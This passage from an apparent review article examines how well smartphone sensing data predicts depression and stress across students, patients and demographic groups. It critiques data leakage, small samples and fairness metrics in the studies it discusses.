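Performance fell mainly because the students changed. Models did nearly as badly on new students from the same universities as on students from a different one, and somewhat better on students they had already seen. Xu and colleagues conclude that differences between individuals are the main obstacle. However, the last row is based on only 81 students who took part in both years, and some of the gain may come from models learning which of them tended to report symptoms.

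The researchers also found that a simple model trained on ten data points from each of the 534 students could tell which student a new point came from 87% of the time. Rescaling every feature to the person's own usual range cut this to about 50%, still far above the 0.2% expected by chance. Rescaling therefore removed only part of the difference between people. The depression models could also use these rescaled features, and most still scored near chance.

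Location data may transfer worst, perhaps because every campus has its own geography. Removing sleep features from Reorder reduced the AUC by 3.5 percentage points, while removing location features reduced it by 2.5, the smallest drop among the four types of data. Müller and colleagues relied on location and step counts, so their result doesn't rule out better predictions from sleep or phone use in a mixed population.

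### Four years at one university

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, repeated the ten-week study at a single university each spring from 2018 to 2021. The four datasets cover 497 undergraduates, some of whom took part more than once. Of these students, 58.9% were women, and about 54% were Asian, 32% white, 7% Hispanic and 3% Black, even though the researchers recruited extra students from minority groups. Only about 16 students were Black, too few for a reliable test of whether a model works for them.

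The researchers compared 18 algorithms in 25 versions by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of depressed and healthy cases a model correctly identifies. As with AUC, 0.5 is chance. The best model trained on the first 80% of each student's data and tested on the rest scored 0.691. When the models were trained on three years and tested on the fourth, all 25 versions scored between 0.498 and 0.547, and the one that had scored 0.691 dropped to 0.502. The algorithm based on the 2015 study by Saeb and colleagues, which uses simple location and phone features, scored 0.536 and tied for best among the nine older algorithms.

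Part of that drop may have occurred because many students in the harder test were not in the training data, whereas everyone in the easier test was.

The pandemic let the researchers study a change in behaviour within the same university. Students in 2020 and 2021 took about half as many daily steps as those in 2018 and 2019, visited fewer places and spent longer on their phones. Models trained on one pair of years and tested on the other scored between 0.495 and 0.528. These scores were only slightly worse than those for any other unseen year, mostly because the latter were already close to chance.

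Some correlations did hold in every year. Students who slept less and unlocked their phones more at night tended to report more symptoms. But even the strongest of these correlations were only a little above 0.1, so a feature can correlate with symptoms in the same direction every year and still be of very little use for predicting a given student's symptoms.

These results weaken the case for attributing Müller and colleagues' gap to demographics. In the four-year study, the training and test participants were undergraduates at the same university, observed in the same season, and the models still failed. A low score in a mixed sample is therefore not evidence of demographic bias by itself, because the same models might do just as badly on another class of students. Comparing groups within one study, where everyone used the same app in the same period, gives better evidence, as in the 2024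 analysis of 650 Americans. The GLOBEM work doesn't show that demographics are unimportant, since every participant was a student.

### Students combined with psychiatric patients

Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, combined data from two very different studies. StudentLife followed 48 students from a Dartmouth programming class in 2013. CrossCheck followed 61 people with schizophrenia and related disorders, treated at a hospital in the New York area, for up to a year between 2015 and 2017. The CrossCheck participants had an average age of 37, and 30% were African American, compared with two of the 48 students. The studies also differed in app, phone model, length and how often participants were asked questions.

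To combine the two datasets, the researchers recalculated the students' data to match the patients', which gave them 44 features averaged over three days, covering movement, conversation, phone unlocks, places visited and sleep. They could not predict depression because the two studies had asked about it differently. Only the questions on sleep quality, stress and calmness were similar, and the students had answered too few about calmness. The researchers then held out one participant at a time and trained two models to predict that person's answers, one on the rest of the same study and the other on both studies.

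Adding the other study's data to training helped a little. The researchers tried 432 combinations of model settings for each symptom and study. Models trained on both studies were significantly better than always predicting the average in 4 to 20% of these combinations, compared with 2 to 6% for models trained on one. The best scores were about the same either way, and most settings produced no useful model. The student results also rest on little data, since only 15 students had answered often enough for the test on sleep and nine for the test on stress.

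Extra data helped most when it made the training set more like the held-out person. But when the researchers trained only on the records most similar to that person's, the predictions mostly got worse. Müller and colleagues had a similarly disappointing result when they grouped people by how they moved. Two people can behave alike and feel quite different, so a model trained on one may not work for the other.

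Adler and colleagues found that adding patients to the students' data, or students to the patients', did little harm and sometimes helped. This is narrower than their conclusion that models trained on combined studies may generalise. They never trained a model on one study alone and tested it on the other, so they didn't find out whether a model built on students would work for patients. If it had failed, nobody could have told whether age, ethnicity, illness or the phone was responsible. The public data also lacked participants' demographic details, so they couldn't compare subgroups.

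### A varied sample with an AUC of 0.99

One large study appears to contradict all this. *Predicting Depression From Smartphone Behavioral Markers Using Machine Learning Methods* (Opoku Asare, Terhorst and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of up to 0.99 for 629 Android users from at least 56 countries. Only 12% were students, and 31% were 45 or older. The participants had installed Carat, a free app that reports on battery use, so they hadn't joined to get help with their mood. The group was still unusual, as 87% were men and only 69 were women.

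The app recorded screen activity, internet connection and app use each time the battery level changed by 1%. Opoku Asare and colleagues turned these logs into 22 features and used them to predict whether a PHQ-8 score was 10 or more. The data included 1,374 completed questionnaires. Half of the participants completed one, and the other half completed between two and seven.

The way they split this data undermines the result. They divided the records into ten parts with equal shares of depressed scores, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, but they describe no step to keep each person's records in the same part. People who answered more than once supplied 77% of the questionnaires, so with a random split, about three in four test records would have come from someone whose other answers were in the training data.

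Recognising those people would help a model considerably, because about 76% of the variation in this dataset came from differences between people, so someone with a high score one fortnight usually had a high score the next. The results for the different models fit this explanation. Three types that can store individual cases in detail, including one that copies the labels of the most similar records, had AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. The logistic regression, which can't memorise individuals, had an AUC of 0.62.

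Opoku Asare and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the relationship between phone use and depression is too complex for a simple model to capture. That is possible, but the complex models had no advantage when Müller and colleagues tested them on people who weren't in the training data. In the Carat data, only one of the 22 features correlated significantly with depression scores, and the correlation was just 0.14.

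Repeat answers can't fully explain the results. About a quarter of the records came from people who answered once, and a model that relied only on recognising people should have missed most of the depressed ones among them, but the best model caught 96% of all depressed records. How the researchers filled gaps in the data may explain the rest. They generated 20 versions of the dataset with slightly different estimates for the missing values, then drew the training data from the combined versions after making sure that no two rows were identical. If several versions of one record remained, near-copies of it would have been in both the training and the test data.

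The models may have used many more rows than there were questionnaires. The logistic regression's accuracy varied by about 1.5 percentage points between the ten parts of the data, but chance alone should have produced a variation of about 4 points if each part had contained only a tenth of the 1,374 records. Rerunning the analysis with all of a person's rows on the same side of the split would show whether having them on both sides affected the accuracy.

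Until then, the 0.99 is not evidence that phone data can detect depression in new people, let alone across 56 countries. The study's baseline, a small decision tree that used only age group and gender, had an AUC of 0.63, slightly above the 0.62 of the logistic regression that used phone data. Opoku Asare and colleagues report no separate results for women or for any age group, and leave subgroup analysis to future research.

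### Forecasts and language models in 2026

The GLOBEM researchers suggested letting a model adjust to each new user during the first few weeks. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, found large gains from this kind of personalisation, again with students. They used the first week of phone data from 215 students in the more recent Dartmouth data to forecast each student's level of depression and anxiety symptoms in the second week.

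The researchers trained the models on the earliest 70% of each student's records, tuned them on the next 10% and tested them on the last 20%. The test therefore measures how well the models perform on students whose earlier records they were trained on. The best general model scored 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance over four levels of severity. Giving the models a code for each student's identity raised some scores by more than 0.3. These codes don't help screen new students, because a student has no code until the model has trained on their answers.

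Feng and colleagues also tried language models, which can make a forecast without training on sensor data. They gave features readable names, arranged the days in a table and asked GPT-4.1 and three versions of the open model Qwen3 to predict the severity level. The language models generally did worse than models trained on the sensor data. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt improved them more than further training did. Summaries of a student's own past data helped more than group averages.

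In principle, a language model that needs no examples avoids one cause of bias, because no small group of students determines how it weighs each feature. But what it has learned about how depressed people use phones comes from books, websites and research papers, and much of the research on phone data is about students. OAK-Mind, described earlier, also draws on that research directly through its prompts. Researchers also can't count the rural people represented in GPT-4.1's training text, as they can the rural participants in Müller and colleagues' data.

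The input features also still reflect campus life. Earlier researchers had chosen the 35 features by studying the same Dartmouth students, and the list includes time spent in study areas and in other students' dormitories. Those rows would be empty or wrong for a bus driver. Unlike a model with a fixed list of features, a language model could interpret different rows written for bus drivers, but someone would have to choose them and check the results.

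The sampling problem remains in full when a model is tested. Accuracy on Dartmouth students shows how well a system works for Dartmouth students, whether or not it learned from them. Language models do make it easier to test on a wider range of people, because researchers need only enough people from a new group to test a model, not enough to train one. Feng and colleagues didn't set out to compare demographic groups. They break down their scores by symptom severity, and none of their six research questions concerns gender, ethnicity or income.

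## Depression risk in 650 Americans, group by group

In 2024, Adler and colleagues compared groups within a single study to learn why depression models lose accuracy in larger and more varied samples. Their best model was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. It tended to give higher risk scores to people who were older, unemployed or poor, whether or not they were depressed. The researchers attributed the problem to behaviours that are associated with depression in some groups and with good health in others. The evidence for the skewed scores is fairly strong, but the evidence that these differences between groups caused the low accuracy is weaker.

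### The participants

The researchers who collected the data recruited people through social media, online advertisements, a registry of people interested in digital mental health research and a national research panel. Participants had to read and write English and own an Android phone that they didn't share. The researchers excluded people who reported bipolar disorder or a psychotic disorder, and recruited extra people with PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more.

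Each of the 650 people in the analysis contributed six samples, one for each reporting week, for a total of 3,900. Each sample pairs two weeks of phone data with a PHQ-8 score, which was 10 or more in 46% of samples.

These people were more varied in age and circumstances than the students in earlier studies. Only 60 were aged 18 to 25, and about three-quarters were between 25 and 54. However, 74% were female, 82% were White, 62% had jobs and 93% had health insurance. The sample included only 22 people aged 65 to 74, 22 Asian Americans and 43 people without insurance. Adler and colleagues focused on the 24 groups with at least 15 members.

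The researchers dropped the 288 people with incomplete answers, 31% of the original sample, so that gaps in the answers wouldn't be mistaken for differences between groups. But in the two-year study of Android and Fitbit users described earlier, the least engaged participants had the most severe symptoms, so the results may not hold for people who stop answering before the end of the 16 weeks.

Recruiting extra depressed people makes the model look more useful than it would be in everyday screening, though it doesn't distort the AUC, which compares depressed people with healthy ones however many there are of each. With an AUC of 0.55, a threshold might flag roughly 60% of depressed people and 50% of healthy ones. About half of the people flagged in this sample would be depressed, compared with about 12% in a clinic where only 10% of patients were depressed.

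### Three measures for each group

Adler and colleagues scored each group with three versions of the AUC. The within-group AUC compares a group's depressed members with its own healthy members. The depressed-member AUC, as this section calls it, compares the group's depressed members with healthy people from all other groups, and a low value means the model tends to miss the group's cases. The healthy-member AUC compares the group's healthy members with depressed people from all other groups, and a low value means the model tends to raise false alarms about them.

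The measures come from work on software that rates how toxic online comments are. Such software had learned to associate words like "gay" and "Muslim" with toxicity because they often appear in abusive comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, wanted measures that would reveal this skew at any threshold. They call the depressed-member AUC BNSP AUC, for "background negative, subgroup positive", and the healthy-member AUC BPSN AUC.

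Adler and colleagues simulated scores to illustrate why the within-group AUC isn't enough. The scores follow the same pattern as those of the four invented people described earlier. The two age groups are equal in size and both have a within-group AUC of 1.00, but healthy younger people score above depressed older people. Pairing a depressed person with a healthy one gives four combinations of age groups, all equally common.

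| Depressed person | Healthy person | Share of all pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Younger | 25% | All |
| Older | Older | 25% | All |
| Younger | Older | 25% | All |
| Older | Younger | 25% | None |

The pooled AUC, the share of all pairs in the right order, is 0.75. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved that any pooled AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for each combination of groups. The weight of a combination is the first group's share of the depressed people multiplied by the second group's share of the healthy people.

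A lopsided sample can hide the failure, as it did in the earlier example of groups A and B. If older people made up a tenth of the simulated sample instead of half, only 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of the pairs would be in the wrong order. The pooled AUC would rise to 0.91, although the model would still rank every depressed older person below every healthy younger one.

Similar within-group AUCs can also hide differences between groups in real scores. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The within-group AUC was 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants, so the model seemed to work slightly better for Black defendants. But when they compared a Black defendant who hadn't reoffended with a white defendant who had reoffended violently, the model rated the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With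 the races swapped, it rated the white defendant as safer 81% of the time.

### Results by age, sex, race, income, insurance and employment

The researchers tried four types of model and reshuffled the 650 people into new training and test sets 100 times. The best type, a random forest, had a median AUC of 0.55, with 95% of the trials between 0.54 and 0.57. *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups*, a public summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), calls the model "only moderately accurate", which overstates its accuracy, since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

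The table gives the group results that Adler and colleagues report as numbers. They show the others on a chart.

| Group (number of people) | Within-group AUC | Depressed-member AUC | Healthy-member AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 25 (60) | – | 0.50 | – |
| Aged 65 to 74 (22) | – | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Men (168) | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
| Women (482) | – | – | 0.52 |
| White (534) | – | 0.49 | – |
| Black (61) | 0.50 | – | 0.48 |
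| Family income under $20,000 (98) | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Family income $100,000 or more (110) | – | 0.45 | – |
| Insured (603) | – | 0.47 | – |
| Uninsured (43) | 0.45 | – | 0.47 |
| Employed (401) | – | 0.43 | – |
| Unemployed (90) | 0.46 | – | 0.38 |

The largest skew is by employment. In 62% of pairs matching a healthy unemployed person with a depressed person from another group, the model gave the healthy person the higher risk. Depressed people with jobs scored below healthy people from other groups more often than above them. The model would therefore tend to direct a clinic towards healthy people who are out of work and overlook depressed people who have jobs.

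Age also has the opposite effect from the simulation, where the model scored younger people too high. The real model scored older people too high, so depressed people aged 65 to 74 were relatively easy to pick out and healthy people that age were more likely to cause false alarms. For sex and insurance, two table entries are the same comparison. For example, 0.52 appears twice because comparing depressed men with healthy women gives both the men's depressed-member AUC and the women's healthy-member AUC.

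Because someone may be both poor and unemployed, the researchers ran a regression to estimate how much each attribute changed the model's score when the others stayed the same. Among healthy people, the unemployed scored 0.03 higher than the employed on the model's scale from 0 to 1, and people aged 65 to 74 scored 0.02 higher than those aged 18 to 25. People with family incomes under $20,000 scored 0.02 higher than those with $100,000 or more. Healthy Black participants scored only 0.01 higher than healthy White participants, so part of the overall skew by race may reflect income and work.

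These small differences affect the results because the AUC depends only on which of two scores is higher, so a gap of 0.003 counts as much as a gap of 0.3. They would matter less to a clinician who looked at the scores themselves and saw that most were similar.

### Skew can also raise the overall score

In the simulated case, the skew lowers the pooled AUC, and Adler and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy drops in mixed samples. But a skew towards a group that really is more depressed can raise the pooled AUC.

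Suppose a sample has 100 unemployed people, of whom 70 are depressed, and 400 employed people, of whom 160 are depressed. A model gives every unemployed person the same high score and every employed person the same low score. The scores don't separate depressed people from healthy people within either group, so both within-group AUCs are 0.50. But 30% of the depressed people are unemployed, compared with 11% of the healthy people, so the pooled AUC is about 0.60.

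That is higher than the real model's 0.55, so some of the model's limited accuracy may come from recognising the behaviour of groups with high rates of depression. Müller and colleagues' results for app users are consistent with this, since answers to a few demographic questions predicted depression slightly better than two weeks of location data did. Adler and colleagues found that a group's rate of depression was sometimes, but not always, related to how the model ranked the group's members against other people. Differences in depression rates therefore probably explain only part of the skew.

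### Behaviours with opposite meanings

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers retrained it on everyone's data and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered each prediction. They then used separate regressions to estimate how these features related to depression within each group. For several features, the direction the model had learned was wrong for some groups.

| Behaviour | Groups where more of it goes with less depression | Groups where more of it goes with more depression |
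|---|---|---|
| Phone use from 6 a.m. to noon | Aged 18 to 25 (−0.77) | Aged 65 to 74 (+0.60) |
| Movement that follows a regular 24-hour pattern | Income $60,000 to $99,999 (−0.21); employed (−0.16) | Income under $20,000 (+0.30); on disability (+0.44) |
| Variety of places visited | Income $60,000 to $99,999 (−0.34) | Income under $20,000 (+0.35) |
| Share of time on the move | Insured (−0.15) | Uninsured (+0.32) |

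The numbers are regression coefficients. For example, −0.77 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in morning phone use roughly halves the odds of depression among the youngest participants, while +0.60 means that it nearly doubles the odds among those aged 65 to 74.

The model predicted less depression for people who used their phones more in the morning, which matches the pattern in young people. Because young people also used their phones more in the morning than older people did, the model generally gave them low scores. It gave high scores to older people who rarely used their phones in the morning, although they were less likely to be depressed than others their age.

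The model also associated more movement with less depression, as earlier studies had. This pattern held for people with jobs, insurance and middle incomes, who made up much of the sample. But among people on low incomes, on disability or without insurance, those who moved around more tended to be more depressed, and the model still gave them lower scores.

Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer people may travel for stressful reasons, such as visiting government benefits offices. Younger people may use their phones for fun and socialising, and older people mainly for necessary messages and information. These explanations are plausible, but the phones recorded only where people were and when they unlocked the screen, so a trip to a benefits office can look the same as a trip to see a friend.

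Some of the reversals could be due to chance. With about 30 features and 24 groups, there are more than 700 relationships to estimate, and about 35 would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The paper's methods mention no correction for this. The result for older people is the least certain. It is based on 22 people and has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.12. The mobility results are more convincing because the intervals are further from zero and the same pattern appears for several features and several measures of disadvantage. However, those measures probably apply to many of the same people.

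### How much the reversals explain

Adler and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a group's size and its within-group AUC, so underrepresentation alone doesn't explain the gaps. Müller and colleagues had found the same in a sample eight times as large. Group size may still matter when the same behaviour has opposite meanings in different groups, as it did in groups A and B. If most participants had been on low incomes, the model might have learned that more movement means more depression and misjudged participants on higher incomes.

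The reversals may reduce the model's accuracy less than the explanation implies. Among people on low incomes, visiting more places goes with more depression. A model that used this relationship alone would reach a within-group AUC of only about 0.6, given a coefficient of 0.35 and assuming the feature's values follow a bell curve in both depressed and healthy people. Combining features could raise the AUC, but the mobility features overlap a good deal. Correcting the directions might therefore improve on 0.55 without making the model accurate enough for clinical use.

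Telling the model each person's group, or training a separate model for each group, would show most directly how much accuracy is lost because the same behaviour can mean opposite things in different groups. The 2024 paper reports neither test. Müller and colleagues' separate models for each demographic group did worse than their single model, and the GLOBEM models failed even on new students at the same university. These opposite meanings are therefore probably one of several causes of low accuracy.

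The reported intervals also make the group results look more certain than they are. They cover the middle 95% of results from 100 reshuffles of the same 650 people, so they measure how much the results depend on who is assigned to each training set, but not how much they would change with a different 650 people. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) separates these two sources of variation mathematically and concludes that repeating the splits reduces only the variation due to splitting.

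The 43 uninsured people had a within-group AUC of 0.45, with a reported interval of 0.41 to 0.51. If half of them were depressed and each person counted once, a standard formula would give a plausible range of about 0.27 to 0.63. For the 98 people on the lowest incomes, the range would be about 0.35 to 0.57, compared with the reported 0.43 to 0.50. Both wider ranges include 0.55, so the model may have worked as well for these groups as for everyone else. The six samples per person add only a little information, since depression scores change slowly.

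The skew by employment is more certain. The healthy-member AUC of 0.38 for unemployed people has a range of about 0.29 to 0.47 on the same assumptions, all below chance. This AUC compares the healthy unemployed people with about 250 depressed people from other groups, so it uses more data than a comparison within a small group.

Many researchers instead calculate intervals from the variation between the five or ten parts of a single split, which causes similar problems. *Cross-validation* (2021) explains that these intervals are too narrow because each data point is used for both training and testing, so the results for the different parts are related. *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026) found that, across 1,833 datasets, such intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 55% of the time.

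Another doubt is that the study overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. Adler and colleagues point out that for poorer workers who couldn't work from home, moving around could mean travelling to a job with a high risk of infection. The link between movement and depression in these groups may therefore have been weaker before the pandemic, or may have weakened since. Repeating the study with newer data from different people would show whether the reversal lasts and whether it appears outside the original sample.

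### Adding demographic details

Adler and colleagues suggest giving the model demographic details as well as phone data, although the earlier work they cite found no benefit. Recent studies of the idea have had mixed results.

*Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model on 242 outpatients in Berlin with depression, anxiety and related disorders. Patients rated emotions such as sadness, fear and guilt on a scale from 1 to 7, up to eight times a day for two weeks, while a smartwatch and phone recorded their heart rate, steps, activity and location. The researchers then added stable details such as age, fitness for work, phone type and medication.

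The added details reduced the random forest's average error from 0.93 to 0.85 points for patients whose earlier data was in the training set, but increased it from 0.87 to 0.93 for 24 new patients. One likely reason is that a combination of age, phone type, medication and treatment history can identify a single person in a sample of this size. A model can then link that combination to the person's usual mood, which doesn't help it predict the mood of new patients. The same could happen with income and employment in any small sample.

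In *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing*, Shen, Park and colleagues (2025) used demographic details to weight their training data. To predict whether each older adult was cognitively impaired, they gave more weight to people of similar age, sex and education. This weighting and the addition of artificial training data together raised a measure similar to AUC from 0.637 to 0.766, where chance was about 0.33. But there were only 36 participants, 12 of them impaired. The impaired participants had about two more years of education than the others, so weighting by education may have given the model a clue to the diagnosis that wouldn't hold in other samples.

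Adding demographic details can also make the skew worse. A model given people's employment status can score all unemployed people higher, as in the invented example above. Its pooled AUC would improve, but healthy unemployed people would receive even more false alarms. Researchers who add these details therefore need to check all three measures again.

### Building for one population

Adler and colleagues question whether researchers should aim for models that work for everyone, and suggest that building them for specific populations may be more practical. In a recent postpartum study, for example, Tang and colleagues recruited 61 first-time mothers in Japan, all iPhone users, and collected their phone data for four weeks. They also asked the mothers to fill in a weekly questionnaire on postnatal depression, which produced 227 scores. About a quarter of the scores were at or above 9, the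 cut-off for being at risk in Japan.

A model using only phone data had an AUC of 0.75 when tested on mothers who weren't in the training data, compared with 0.66 for demographic details alone. Adding demographic details to the phone data barely changed the AUC (0.76), but adding daily self-reports of mood and sleep raised it to 0.83. These scores are far higher than 0.55, plausibly because the mothers share a daily routine.

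Tang and colleagues chose the model's 17 features from 364 candidates using every mother's depression scores, including those of the mothers they later used for testing. With so few people, some features will match the scores by chance, and choosing them this way makes the test too easy. The 0.75 is also the best result among four types of model, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.69. At the threshold they used, the model raised a false alarm in 56% of the weeks in which a mother wasn't at risk.

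Even in this narrow population, the links between behaviour and depression differed by employment. Travelling more by car in the morning was associated with lower depression scores among unemployed mothers, but there was no comparable link among employed mothers. Tang and colleagues suggest that unemployed mothers may be going out by choice while employed mothers are commuting. Walking around late at night was associated with more depression in both groups, but more strongly among unemployed mothers. Tang and colleagues don't report separate AUCs for the two groups, so the effect of these differences on errors is unknown.

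A model for one population covers fewer people and still has to work for the groups within it. Each new population also needs its own participants and questionnaires. A cheaper first step is to run a model in what Adler and colleagues call "silent mode", making predictions for a clinic's patients that nobody acts on. Staff could then compare the predictions with questionnaire results for each group before using the model.

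### Personalising the model

Adler and colleagues built a personalised model, which could learn each person's own pattern if the meaning of a behaviour varies from person to person. It reached an AUC of 0.68, whereas predicting that each person's first PHQ-8 result would repeat reached more than 0.80.

The rule can't find new cases or detect when someone gets worse, which is what a clinic would want phone data for. But a personalised model usually needs at least one answer from each person, and that answer is enough to apply the rule. A model that scores 0.68 therefore does worse than the rule would with the answers used to set the model up.

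In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) found that about 77% of the studies they examined ignored patients' own baselines. For some measures of mood, always guessing a person's own average explains more than 80% of the variation across all ratings. The researchers proposed reporting "user lift", which measures how much a model improves on that guess.

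Recent studies that compare models with simply guessing each person's average find modest gains at best. In the Berlin study, guessing each known patient's average gave an error of 0.600 points, and the best personalised model gave 0.596. Hammelrath and colleagues conclude that much of what a model can predict is the stable difference between people, rather than the hour-to-hour changes an app would need to time its offers of help.

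In *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) predicted whether 95 South Korean adults would have a higher, lower or unchanged depression score after two weeks. The AUC was 0.74 when the model's inputs included the first score and 0.57 when they didn't. Most participants had few symptoms, and a score of zero can't fall, so the first score alone rules out some outcomes.

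Kim and colleagues also tested for demographic gaps. Their model for changes in anxiety was right for 50% of people aged 27 or under and 70% of older people, and for 53% of women and 67% of men. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and the researchers attribute them to random variation. But each group had only about 50 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The 20-point gap between age groups would matter a great deal if it held up in a larger sample.

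Following a few people for much longer gives more encouraging results. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) built a separate model for each of 11 German patients with recurrent depression, using up to a year of phone and smartwatch data. For eight of the patients, simple linear models predicted later symptoms better than the patient's own average did. The improvement ranged from 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale, so for some patients it was too small to matter. The most useful type of data differed between patients, which suggests sorting people by age or income would not have been enough.

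Personalisation seemed to work in *Passive Sensing of Prediction of Moment-To-Moment Depressed Mood among Undergraduates* (2020), which predicted depressed students' hourly mood over a week. Predicted and reported mood had a correlation of 0.587, and accuracy didn't differ significantly by race. The predictions still helped after the researchers accounted for the previous mood rating, but one previous rating is a weaker baseline than a person's average. The result also covers only students who were already depressed.

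Personalisation could also introduce its own bias, because people have to answer questions before a model can learn from them. The method of Schreynemackers and colleagues needed at least 90 days of answers from each patient, and four of their 15 patients didn't provide enough. In the Berlin study, 72% of the people excluded, mostly for missing data, were fit for work, compared with 81% of those who remained. Personalised models may therefore be especially hard to build for people who are too unwell to work.

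## Gender and ethnicity in two small studies of mental health and stress

Gender made little visible difference to the depression model tested on 650 Americans, but two smaller studies found larger gaps. *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms* (Park, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model using call logs classified 87% of men correctly but only 71% of women. A correction cut that gap to under two percentage points. *Biased Bots* (Timmons, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model of hourly stress worked less well for women than for men and overestimated how often Hispanic women were stressed. Both results depend on small groups, with 21 women in the 2022 study and probably about 25 Hispanic women in the 2024 one.

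### Call logs from 55 people

Park and colleagues reused data from an earlier ten-week study. An app had recorded participants' calls, which gave features such as call volume, variety of contacts and time of day. Fifty-nine participants also answered a mental health questionnaire in person. The original researchers could use data from only 45 of them, because some had skipped a survey and others had mistyped their phone's identification number. Park and colleagues accepted numbers that were wrong by one digit, which gave them complete data for 55 people, 34 men and 21 women.

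The researchers split the questionnaire scores at the median, so a "low" score meant worse mental health than the typical participant's, not an illness. They then trained five types of model to predict who scored high or low, testing each with fivefold cross-validation repeated 100 times.

| Model | Men classified correctly | Women classified correctly | Men minus women (points) | Margin either way (points) | Gap reported (points) |
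|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87.2% | 71.3% | 15.9 | 22 | 15.9 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 70.4% | 49.6% | 20.8 | 26 | 21.0 |
| Logistic regression | 66.6% | 47.4% | 19.2 | 27 | 19.7 |
| Support vector machine | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6.4 | 26 | 12.2 |
| Neural network | 58.7% | 61.9% | −3.2 | 27 | 12.1 |

The margins come from a standard formula, not from the paper. The reported gap appears to be the average size of the difference across the 100 runs, regardless of which gender did better. That would explain why the neural network has a reported gap of 12.1 points although it was slightly more accurate for women. Measured this way, a gap will appear even when a model serves two groups equally well, because chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Park and colleagues write that all five models did worse for women, but in their figures only four did.

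### How much 21 women can show

As a hypothetical example of how such margins arise, suppose a model is right for 80% of 25 women and 70% of 30 men, a gap of 10 points. The variance of an accuracy p measured on n people is p(1 − p)/n, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 / 25 = 0.0064 for the women and 0.7 × 0.3 / 30 = 0.0070 for the men. The square root of their sum is 0.116, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 23 points either way. The 95% interval for the true gap therefore runs from 13 points in the men's favour to 33 points in the women's.

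Detecting a true 10-point gap reliably would take far more people. With the usual 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and 80% chance of finding one that does, each group would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10², or about 290 people.

The random forest was right for about 30 of the 34 men and 15 of the 21 women. This 16-point gap in accuracy has a margin of error of 22 points, so the plausible range is from 7 points in the women's favour to 38 in the men's. None of the other four gaps is distinguishable from zero either. Reliably detecting a true gap of 16 points would require about 100 people of each gender. With 34 men and 21 women, the chance of detecting it is only a little more than a quarter.

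Yet Park and colleagues report a P value below 0.001 for every model. They calculated these values from the 100 runs, which reshuffle the same 55 people, so running the models 1,000 times would lower the P values without adding any participants. The intervals in the study of 650 Americans have the same weakness.

Kim and colleagues used a more suitable test in their South Korean study. They shuffled the participants' gender labels 2,000 times, keeping the groups the same size, and retrained the model after each shuffle. The P value was the share of shuffles that produced a gap larger than the real one. By this test, the 14-point gender gap in their anxiety model could easily have arisen by chance.

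Park and colleagues suggest that their models did worse for women because they were trained on too few women. But women made up 38% of the sample, and in the two larger American studies of depression, a group's size was unrelated to how well the model worked for it. Training the model on 21 men and 21 women would have directly tested this explanation.

### Measures borrowed from hiring

Park and colleagues calculated four more measures for the random forest, treating a prediction of high mental health as the favourable outcome.

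| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive gap | Share of high scorers correctly rated high | −0.9 points | 3.7 points | 0 |
| False positive gap | Share of low scorers wrongly rated high | 33.4 points | 5.6 points | 0 |
| Statistical parity difference | Share of each gender rated high | 26.1 points | −2.7 points | 0 |
| Disparate impact | Women's share rated high divided by men's | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1 |

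In American employment law, disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral has very different results for different groups. Regulators use an "80% rule" as a guide, treating a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' rates as a warning sign. Before the correction, the model rated women high about two-thirds as often as men, well below that limit.

The measure suits hiring better than screening, because every applicant wants the job, but a person with poor mental health gains nothing from a model that rates them high. The false positive gap is therefore the most worrying figure in the table, since a false positive here is someone who may need help and wouldn't be offered it. Park and colleagues report the size of this gap but not which gender had the higher rate. Unequal shares of high ratings aren't necessarily a fault. If more women than men in the study really had low scores, an accurate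 model would rate fewer women high.

### Making two distributions match

To reduce the gap, Park and colleagues used the disparate impact remover, which changes the data before a model is trained on it. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. It starts from the idea that a rule can't treat men and women very differently if nobody could work out a person's gender from the data the rule uses.

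They proved a precise version of this. A rule that selects half of the women breaks the 80% rule if it selects at least 62.5% of the men. Guessing "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone else would then be wrong for 50% of the women and at most 37.5% of the men, an average error of at most 43.75%. So if no method of guessing gender from the data can get its average error that low, no rule based on the data that selects half of the women can break the 80% rule.

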